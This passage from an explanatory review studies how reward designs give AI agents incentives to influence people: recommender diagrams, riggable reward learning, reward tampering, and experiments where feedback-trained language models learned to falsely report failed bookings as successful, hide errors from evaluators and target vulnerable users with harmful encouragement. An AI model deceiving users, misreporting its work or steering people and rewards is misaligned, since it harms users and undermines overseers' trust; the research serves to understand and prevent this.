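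To remove the incentive on influenced opinions, the engineers have to break that path. They can't remove the arrow from posts to opinions, because people react to what they read, but they can choose what the agent's reward depends on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to the reward and adds one from the model to the reward. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find posts that the user would like.

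With the numbers above, the model predicts 4 clicks on political posts and 5 on apolitical ones for a user who starts out moderate, so the redesign changes the optimal policy to showing apolitical posts. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) extends the same definition to any delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately.

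The drawback of the redesign is that a fixed model does not update when the user changes. Someone who has lost interest in football and taken up gardening would keep getting posts about football.

It also depends heavily on how the engineers train the model. Suppose they train it on records of whole feeds, using each user's original opinions to predict total clicks. Past users who started out moderate clicked on 9 posts in a political feed, because the feed polarised them along the way. The model therefore predicts 9 clicks for a political feed and 5 for an apolitical one:

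| What the agent earns | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 9 | 5 | Political |
| Prediction for someone who stays moderate | 4 | 5 | Apolitical |
| Prediction learned from whole feeds | 9 | 5 | Political |

In the last row, the agent behaves exactly as it did before the redesign. Yet the diagram is correct, and it has no path through this user's changed opinion, because the model would predict 9 clicks even if the posts failed to polarise this user. The theorem therefore holds, but it doesn't stop the agent from influencing the user's opinion.

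Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone. Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post while collecting the training data, or using a model that treats posts as independent. They also conclude more generally that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. Here, the predicted effect of polarisation is a proxy for polarisation itself.

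### When an arrow is missing from the diagram

A different failure occurs when the diagram is wrong. In the theorem, a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another, so leaving out a real effect can produce a proof of something false.

Such a mistake can be impossible to detect from the data. Two of the four numbers in the first table describe situations that never arise, because political posts always leave the user polarised and apolitical posts never do. The platform's records would therefore contain only the 9 and the 5. An analyst could fully explain these numbers by assuming that people click more on political posts and that opinions don't affect clicks. A diagram drawn on these assumptions has no arrow from $O$ to $U$, so it implies that the agent has no incentive to change opinions, even though 5 of the agent's 9 clicks depend on changing them.

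The paper's appendix contains two diagrams with the same problem. They give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the one with the extra arrow shows the correct incentive. Running more policies and recording the results would therefore not reveal the mistake. The analyst would need an experiment that separates the effect of posts from the effect of opinions, such as measuring clicks on political posts before the user's opinion has had time to change. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues also report that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

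Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. This is a reasonable point in favour of the redesign, because it's much easier to check that a reward formula reads from a frozen file than to check that opinions have no effect on clicks. But the check has to include everything that can change the file.

For example, suppose the redesigned recommender runs for two weeks and shows ten posts a week. An engineer draws the diagram with a fixed user model and correctly concludes that this diagram contains no incentive on influenced opinions. A colleague then schedules a routine update that refits the model to the user's current opinion after the first week. The true diagram now has an arrow from the influenced opinion to the model, and a path from the model to the second week's reward.

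If the agent chooses the posts for both weeks as one decision, apolitical posts in both weeks earn 5 + 5 = 10 predicted clicks. Political posts in both weeks earn 4 + 9 = 13, because the model's user is polarised by the second week. Apolitical posts followed by political ones earn 9, and the reverse earns 6. The optimal policy therefore polarises the user, and the engineer's proof does not rule this out because it was about a system that the company no longer ran. If the agent showed the same political posts but the user stayed moderate, it would earn 4 + 4 = 8, so 5 of the 13 predicted clicks depend on the changed opinion.

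### One decision by an optimal agent

Most recommenders make many decisions, but the theorem allows only one. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to apply it anyway. One is to treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision, as in the two-week example. The other is to analyse the first decision and assume a policy for all later ones.

With the second method, whether the app has an incentive to hook the reader depends on what we assume it will do later. Take the news app from earlier, with two visits. If we assume it will show a varied article on the second visit, showing an outrage article on the first earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 expected clicks, against 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for a varied one. If we assume an outrage article on the second visit, an outrage article on the first earns 1.3 and a varied one 0.9. A proof about the first decision therefore doesn't apply to an app that doesn't follow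 the assumed policy.

Carroll and colleagues note the single-decision limit and cite a 2023 work by Everitt and others that discusses possible ways to extend the definitions to several decisions. Another difficulty arises when the person in the diagram also makes strategic choices. In the recommender example, the user is a fixed function that turns posts and opinions into clicks. A real user who realises that the app is choosing posts to provoke her may stop clicking on principle, so her response depends on the agent's policy as well as on the posts she has seen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams.

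The definition of an instrumental control incentive also refers only to optimal policies. This matters less than it may seem for proofs based on a missing path, since they show that no policy, optimal or not, earns any reward through $X$. But an agent may still polarise users even if it earns no reward by doing so. A recommender might learn to show political posts while the platform rewards actual clicks, then keep showing them after the redesign because it has had too little training on the new reward.

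### Two definitions of incentive

Under the broader definition from Carroll and colleagues, an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy influences the person, even as a side effect. In the redesigned recommender, this can happen without an instrumental control incentive. If a moderate user would click on 6 political posts out of ten, rather than the 4 in the original table, the fixed model predicts 6 clicks for political posts and 5 for apolitical ones. Every optimal policy then shows political posts and polarises the user. If doing nothing would have left the user moderate, there is an incentive for influence. But there is no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, because the agent would get the same 6 clicks if the user stayed moderate.

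However, the broader definition doesn't include everything that the other one does. Suppose the agent is again rewarded for actual clicks, but political posts annoy people, so that a polarised user clicks on only 3 of them. Political posts now earn 3 clicks and apolitical posts earn 5, so the optimal policy is to show apolitical posts, which leave the user moderate. If the user would also stay moderate under inaction, there is no incentive for influence. There is still an instrumental control incentive, because a polarised user would click on only 2 of the apolitical posts instead of 5. An instrumental control incentive exists if the substitution makes a difference, so the definition also counts an agent that benefits from keeping someone as they are.

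This second case is harmless as long as the agent can only choose between two kinds of post. But if the user's friends are gradually drawing her into politics and the agent can hide their messages, it would get more reward by hiding them. So an instrumental control incentive can be a sign of risk before any optimal policy influences anyone.

The more useful definition depends on what a proof needs to establish. A missing path supports the claim that the system has no incentive to change people's preferences, but the system could still change them by any amount as a side effect. Relying on that claim alone makes sense only if such accidental changes are usually mild, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is true in many real domains, including recommendation.

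They also give an example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which the two definitions give different answers for a person rather than a feed. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left alone, he never pursues it. An AI assistant that scores every step by his *original* preferences, much as the redesigned recommender does, will encourage him to write. He becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. Every optimal policy changes what he wants, so there is an incentive for influence.

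The assistant also has an instrumental control incentive on Derek's preferences if they affect whether he keeps writing. If he would keep writing however he feels about it, his new dislike of poetry has no effect on the assistant's reward, and the incentive is absent. If the dislike might make him give up, his preferences affect the reward through what he does. The assistant would then gain by keeping him keen, even though the reward formula doesn't include his current preferences. A diagram that includes only the variables in that formula would omit this path.

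## Rewards that come from the person being influenced

A recommender's posts affect people's opinions, and those opinions affect its reward only by changing what people click. The link is more direct when people supply the reward by rating what the agent does. The agent's action changes the person, and the changed person's rating becomes the reward that the agent trains on.

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, or agent, is trained to maximize the reward model's score. If the engineers collect every comparison before training begins, the agent can't influence the comparisons. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the harder case, in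 which the agent learns its reward function and maximizes it at the same time. The agent can then also increase its reward by influencing the feedback people give.

### Learning a reward or choosing one

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy. It yields 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine yields 1 point to a child who wants to be a doctor.

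In general, the agent takes $n$ actions and makes an observation after each, which produces a history $h_n = a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n$. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a score. A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The child's rule gives the banker reward a probability of 1 if the history contains the answer "banker". The agent then chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

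$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n),$$

where $\xi$ is its prior, meaning the probabilities it initially assigns to the environments it might be in. The reward function that scores a history is the one the agent has learned by the end of it. So the agent can raise its score by doing well under a given reward function, or by ending up with a more generous one.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that restrict the second option. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the candidate reward functions after a history. The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average,

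$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n),$$

is the same for every policy, whatever the history $h_m$ so far. In other words, no policy shifts the reward that the agent expects to learn.

The process is uninfluenceable if it only learns facts that the environment $\mu$ has already settled. There must be a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

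$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Whether the child's process has these properties depends on what the child believes about its parents:

| The child's belief | Reward it expects to learn | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor, whichever parent it asks | Uninfluenceable |
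| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Half banker, half doctor, whichever parent it asks | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker and father will say doctor | Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | Riggable |

The middle row is influenceable because of the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child there becomes certain of the banker reward after asking the mother, and of the doctor reward after asking the father. To match both outcomes, $\eta$ would have to assign that environment the banker reward and also the doctor reward, which no rule can do.

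### Actions that are worse under every reward

Now suppose that the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother costs a point under either reward function:

| Candidate reward | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both rows. But asking the mother produces the banker reward and a score of 9, while asking the father produces the doctor reward and a score of 1, so the child asks the mother.

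A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, a forum post that presents an earlier version of this argument, gives an example about changing what someone wants. An agent can give a person heroin or first ask whether he wants it. If it gives him heroin, he is ecstatic, and it learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, he says no, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better by 2 points under both functions, but the agent scores each action with the function it would learn from taking that action, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives him the heroin.

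Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead an optimal agent to make it. An agent with a riggable process may still not behave this way, since its actual rewards may not be the ones that the relabelling requires.

Their experiments show two milder symptoms. An agent in a small grid can step north to collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or south to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Every step costs 0.1. The agent can ask the mother or the father which reward to use, and if it asks neither, it uses an equal mixture of the two. When it knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother and back before taking the money, and scores 9.5. Going straight north would have been better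 by 0.4 under both rewards, but the agent would then have used the mixture.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asks neither of them, because it can predict the answer. It takes the money and scores 4.9 under the mixture, compared with 0.7 if it had asked the father.

### The theorem and its partial converse

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof rests on a fact about probability, which is that someone who updates correctly on evidence can't expect the evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction:

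$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\pi$. Since an uninfluenceable process derives its reward from beliefs about $\mu$, its expected reward function doesn't depend on $\pi$ either. Similarly, a patient can choose which blood test to take, but no accurate test will lower, on average, the probability that she is ill.

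The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history. The construction may need a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. Each deterministic environment specifies a response to every sequence of actions, including those the agent never tries.

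The construction of the new process starts with the average reward before any evidence arrives. For each environment, it then adds the change in the average reward that each possible answer would cause, including answers to questions the agent never asks. Because the original process is unriggable, the changes from unasked questions average out to zero, leaving only the changes from the actual history.

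In the coin-toss version of the career example, hearing "banker" from either parent changes the average from $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$ to $R_B$, a change of $\frac12(R_B - R_D)$. In the environment where both parents would say "banker", the construction adds this change to the original average twice, giving $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$. If the parents would disagree, the changes cancel and the reward is $\frac12 R_B + \frac12 R_D$. A child who has heard "banker" from the mother considers these two environments equally likely, and their average is $R_B$, as it should be.

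The construction works mathematically, but neither parent recommended $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$ as a goal. The equivalence guarantees only that the agent behaves the same way, even if that behaviour is bad. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it earns the point if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

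By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same optimal behaviour, so it also rewards an agent for deliberately losing the game. Uninfluenceability therefore prevents the agent from steering the reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward was worth pursuing.

### When there is no prior fact to learn

The definition of uninfluenceability requires the environment to determine the reward, or at least its probabilities, before the agent acts. This requirement is plausible if the person already knows what she wants and the agent only has to find out. But people can also form preferences while being asked about them, according to psychological work by Lichtenstein and Slovic that Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

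Suppose a teenager has no musical taste yet. If an app plays her jazz for a month, she will love jazz, and if it plays her folk, she will love folk. Both statements are true before the app does anything, but we can't infer from either which music she wants. Her case is like that of the family where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If the app asks her at the end of the month and adopts her answer, its process is riggable, and it will play jazz if jazz fans are easier to please.

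Designers can still meet the definition by choosing $\eta$ themselves. They might count both possible tastes equally, or use the taste the teenager would have developed without the app. Either rule makes the reward a fixed fact about the environment, so the theorem applies and guarantees that the app can't steer this reward. The theorem doesn't show that she would accept the designers' rule, or that her taste stays the same.

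Uninfluenceability also conflicts with letting people correct an agent while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback for systems whose users are supposed to be able to change their minds.

### Rewards from a world without the agent

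Armstrong and colleagues describe a general way to make a process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward itself. If we instead tell it to maximize the reward that someone *would have* written had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because its message isn't evidence about what would have happened without the agent.

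Formally, the designers pick a default policy $\pi_0$ and give each environment the rewards that the original process would have learned under it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

In the grid where both parents would say "doctor", a counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9. The agent that avoided the question scores −0.1 by the same standard. Because the experiments take the counterfactual reward as correct, they measure how much an agent loses by departing from it but don't test whether it is the right standard.

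*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same idea with causal diagrams. Its default is a "safe" policy designed to influence the reward as little as possible. For the agent to work out what would have happened under that policy, people's feedback must come from causal mechanisms that the agent can learn, and those mechanisms must work the same way in the actual world and the hypothetical one. That is a strong assumption about someone who has spent a year with an AI companion, because the year may have changed how she responds to everything else.

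Choosing a default policy raises the same difficulties as choosing an inaction policy. A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, if a user learns from the agent that she is allergic to peanuts, the counterfactual reward may still favour satay.

An incentive to gather information also remains. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates someone to learn more about her preferences. They find the same incentive in what they call direct learning, which treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Direct learning doesn't need a default policy, but designers must specify how feedback relates to the hidden reward, and the agent can't check this from data because it never observes that reward. If the designers assume users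 are roughly rational, the agent will misread feedback from users it has manipulated.

### Sticking to the current reward

A simpler remedy is to evaluate future outcomes with the reward function that the agent has now. The comment about heroin proposes this, and Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. If $\Theta_t$ is the setting of the reward function at time $t$, an ordinary agent at time $k$ maximizes the first of these sums and a current-reward agent maximizes the second:

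$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

A future change to $\Theta$ would not raise the second sum directly, but it could change what the agent does later. The result therefore depends on whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which the designers want diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the reward directly. Optimal agents behave as follows:

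| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the reward to count both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current-reward, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignoring later changes | Does not avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |

The agent in the last row plans as if its current reward function will never change, even though it will, so it has no reason to prevent or cause the correction.

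Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two assumptions. Each reward function must score only the state of the world, not later versions of itself, and the reward function must be private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. They also assume, for the agent that anticipates changes, that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works, and show that this agent's only incentive is then to keep its reward function as it is.

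Unlike a file on a company's server, a person's preferences can't be private in this sense, because people act on them. Derek's poetry assistant, for instance, would gain nothing by changing its record of his original preferences, but it could gain by keeping him keen on writing. The proof therefore rules out tampering with the reward function, but not influence on the person whose preferences the function is supposed to represent.

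Current rewards may also be the wrong ones. A current-reward agent that starts with natural Bob's scores leaves him alone. But if a friend has already converted him, the agent uses influenced Bob's scores and keeps showing him conspiracy content. Everitt and colleagues limit their results to learning a single intended task. They leave to future work side effects and the incentives of agents whose objectives are intrinsic rather than supplied by a user.

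### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The danger discussed so far is that the agent changes the reward function. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that an agent can go wrong even if the reward function never changes. The human evaluator in their model has a fixed reward function and no changing moods, but sees only part of what the agent did and has to guess the rest.

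Let $G$ be the true score of a sequence of events, and let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be the score the evaluator expects it to have after seeing what is visible. When comparing two sequences, the evaluator prefers the one with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$, with some random error. If what she sees is a deterministic function of what happened, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Let $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ under a policy $\pi$. RLHF then favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

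In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while its user reads a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that installation succeeds half the time, success is worth 10, an honestly reported failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. The true average is then 2.5 if the assistant reports failures honestly and 2 if it hides them.

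When the log doesn't show a hidden failure, the user can't tell whether the assistant failed or never tried. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is only 10%, and not trying is worth 0, she values that outcome at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.7 on average, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. RLHF would favor honesty only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

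Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They measure how much, on average, the evaluator overestimates a policy ($\bar E^+$) and underestimates it ($\bar E^-$). A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its $\bar E^+$ and its apparent score are both higher.

The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy lowers $\bar E^-$ but also lowers the true score. In the paper's example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the user is too suspicious of silence, so the assistant prints a long log that she would rather not read. Similarly, a doctoral student might spend a whole supervision meeting proving that he worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

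The paper's main theorem compares a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is optimal under RLHF. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation or overjustification, or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The reason is that apparent and true scores differ by exactly the two errors:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

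Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises the apparent score and lowers the true one, so the apparent score minus the true score increases. This difference can increase only if overestimation increases or underestimation decreases. $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation if overestimation increases, and of overjustification if underestimation decreases.

In this model, nothing the agent does changes the function that RLHF learns, so the agent isn't rigging the learning process. But it still gains by giving the evaluator false beliefs. Since beliefs are part of a person's cognitive state, an uninfluenceable reward function can reward the agent for influencing the person.

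Modelling the evaluator's beliefs correctly helps only partly. Lang and colleagues prove that several scoring functions can still fit all her choices equally well. In the installation example, a success looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her feedback can't determine a separate value for each case. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, an algorithm given a correct model of how she formed beliefs found the true optimum three times, while ordinary RLHF never did.

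### Training language models on user approval

These theorems describe optimal agents, so they don't show whether ordinary training finds such strategies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

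The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded. It also learned to omit the drawbacks of harmful actions that undecided users were considering, which made those users much more likely to go ahead. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

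In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, gave them harmful encouragement, and behaved properly with everyone else. Targeting them can raise the average reward even though they are few, because the model gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose harmful encouragement gains half a point with a vulnerable user and loses half a point with anyone else. Offering it to everyone would lower the average reward by 0.48 points per user, while offering it only to the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.01.

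Safety measures had mixed results. The therapy model remained harmful even when up to 75% of its training data came from safety datasets, although its scores on standard safety tests improved. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

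The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. Most of the learned behaviour exploited what users already wanted. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulative strategies, but weak evidence about lasting changes to anyone's preferences.

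Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Llama model at Meta partly on the heart emojis that people attach to chatbot replies. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "Love Reactions", then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test on real users, with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the larger increase amounts to about 3 more hearts per 10,000 replies.

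Both helpfulness and safety scores fell as a result, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. The replies became more bubbly, and when Han and colleagues optimised too hard for hearts, the model repeatedly signed off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals. This confirms that a model can find easy ways to win approval from real people. The study counted reactions and did not follow users' preferences over time, so it doesn't show whether those preferences changed.

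Recommender designers are making similar choices. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a video recommender trained with a learned reward model against one trained directly on users' responses. Training with the reward model raised watch time by 0.537%, and training on the responses raised it by 0.610%. The report argues that using responses directly reduces the risk of reward hacking because they reflect users' real preferences. This prevents errors specific to a learned reward model. But if the recommender changes what people want to watch, their responses will reflect the new preferences, so watch time will rise whether the recommender satisfies existing preferences or creates new ones.

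Flattery also has sources other than training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined every saved training stage of language models with fully open training pipelines. It found that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, seems to arise mainly before preference training, while a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers. A chatbot's flattery is therefore weaker evidence that its reward gave it an incentive to flatter. This doesn't conflict with Williams and colleagues, who measured their model before and after training on feedback and found that the problems grew.

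### What labellers believe about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether changing people's beliefs about an agent changes the feedback they give it. They recruited 259 people to help train a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then saw pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, fast in one and cautiously in the other, and chose one clip from each pair.

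After removing inattentive participants and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. So the study supports the claim that beliefs affect feedback, but one experiment of this size can't establish how strongly.

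The participants probably hadn't changed their minds about the value of speed or safety. Someone who values both has good reason to prefer cautious driving from a car that tends to crash. But a reward model is trained only on their choices, so it would learn a more cautious reward from one group than from the other.

This matters for training because labellers also form beliefs by watching the agent they are training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them representative examples of its current behaviour between rounds of feedback, so that their beliefs are accurate. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which someone selects examples to get the labels they want. Accurate beliefs should improve the labels, but they also make the labels depend on what the agent does. If an agent planned across several rounds and received more reward when labellers favoured speed, it would have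 a reason to drive carefully until they trusted it.

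## Rewards that do not come from people

If people's ratings give an agent a reason to change those people, engineers might try computing the reward from something else. Unsupervised reinforcement learning computes it from how unfamiliar a state is, how easily a program can tell the agent's behaviours apart, or how much the agent can affect what happens next. These reward formulas don't include a term for ratings, clicks or preferences.

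People can still affect the quantities that the formulas measure. The agent's action may change what someone wants, which changes what that person does, which changes a state that earns reward. If such a path exists, the agent may earn more reward by influencing people, even though nobody supplied a label.

### Novelty bonuses

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the present visit, a typical bonus is

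$$r(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. The first visit earns $\beta$, the fourth earns half as much and the hundredth a tenth. When there are too many states to count, designers can train a second program to predict what the agent will observe next, and reward the agent for the size of the prediction error.

The person in the earlier example likes the furniture where it is. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that sees her living room once a day for 100 days earns $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{100}$, or about 18.6, if the room never changes. If the agent can instead spend the first ten days persuading her to enjoy redecorating, and she then rearranges the room every night, it earns about 5 over the first ten days and 1 on each of the other ninety, for a total of about 95.

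This assumes, as before, that the agent has no easier source of novelty, such as a window onto a busy street.

A bonus for prediction error also rewards the agent when it fails to predict what people do. The agent would therefore gain by making people less predictable, whereas Russell's recommender gains by making them more predictable.

### Skill discovery

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train an agent to find a set of distinct behaviours, called skills. Each episode starts with a randomly drawn skill label $Z$, and the agent's policy depends on that label. A second program, the discriminator, predicts the label from each state the agent reaches. The agent's reward is higher when the discriminator gives the true label a high probability.

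The quantity behind this reward is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write $H(Z)$ for the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, measured in bits, and $H(Z \mid S)$ for the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The agent maximizes

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S),$$

and its reward in state $s$ under skill $z$ is

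$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing that skill and $q(z \mid s)$ is the discriminator's probability for it. The full objective also includes a bonus for acting randomly within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart.

Simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips without any task reward. The half cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to fall over.

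Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent therefore does best if it visits many states overall but few under any one skill. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) adds that the agent gets the most reward in familiar states where the skills are easy to tell apart, and none for visiting new ones. Unlike an agent that seeks novelty, it would benefit if people had stable habits, provided it could give them different habits under different skills.

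Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in grid worlds, the optimal agent divides the states evenly between its skills, and each skill spends equal time in each of its states. If a person's visible preference worked like one more coordinate of the grid, the agent would make her hold each possible preference for an equal share of the time, regardless of what she would have wanted if left alone. Real preferences are harder to change than a position on a grid, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

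*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that methods that maximise mutual information give zero probability to all but a small number of policies. They favour policies that lead to states far from the average. If changing what people in a household want would let the agent bring about states it couldn't otherwise reach, a policy that does so is a natural candidate for selection.

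### A counterexample with two skills

The following made-up counterexample doesn't come from any of these papers. A household robot has two skills, each selected half the time. With the first, it tries to park in the left corner of the room, and with the second, it tries to park in the right corner. Its wheels slip, so it reaches the intended corner only 75% of the time.

The robot's owner has a lamp that glows red or blue. If left alone, she always chooses blue, but the robot can reliably make her prefer either colour through the pictures it shows her. At the end of the episode, the discriminator sees which corner the robot is in and what colour the lamp is.

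If the robot relies on parking, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the corner is

$$H(0.75) = -0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

The corner therefore provides $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$ bits of information about the skill. If the robot instead makes its owner prefer red under the first skill and leaves her preferring blue under the second, the lamp reveals the skill with certainty. The reward is then 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely skills.

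A policy that doesn't change the owner's taste leaves the lamp blue under both skills, so it earns at most 0.19 bits. Every optimal policy therefore influences her, and she comes to prefer red in half of all episodes, when otherwise she never would. The bonus for random action doesn't change this. Eysenbach and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1, so even if influencing her meant giving up one bit of randomness, the robot would lose 0.1 and gain 0.81.

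A robot with better wheels could earn the full bit by parking accurately. One of its optimal policies would then leave the owner alone, so by the definition there would be no incentive for influence. But the designers choose the number of skills, and with four equally likely skills there are 2 bits to reveal. Two corners can reveal only one of them. The lamp can reveal the other, so there would again be an incentive for influence.

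### The agent's own empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an actor can affect later states. The usual definition dates from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin and others. For an agent in state $s$ that takes $n$ actions $A^n$ and ends up in state $S_n$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A^n \mid s)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s).$$

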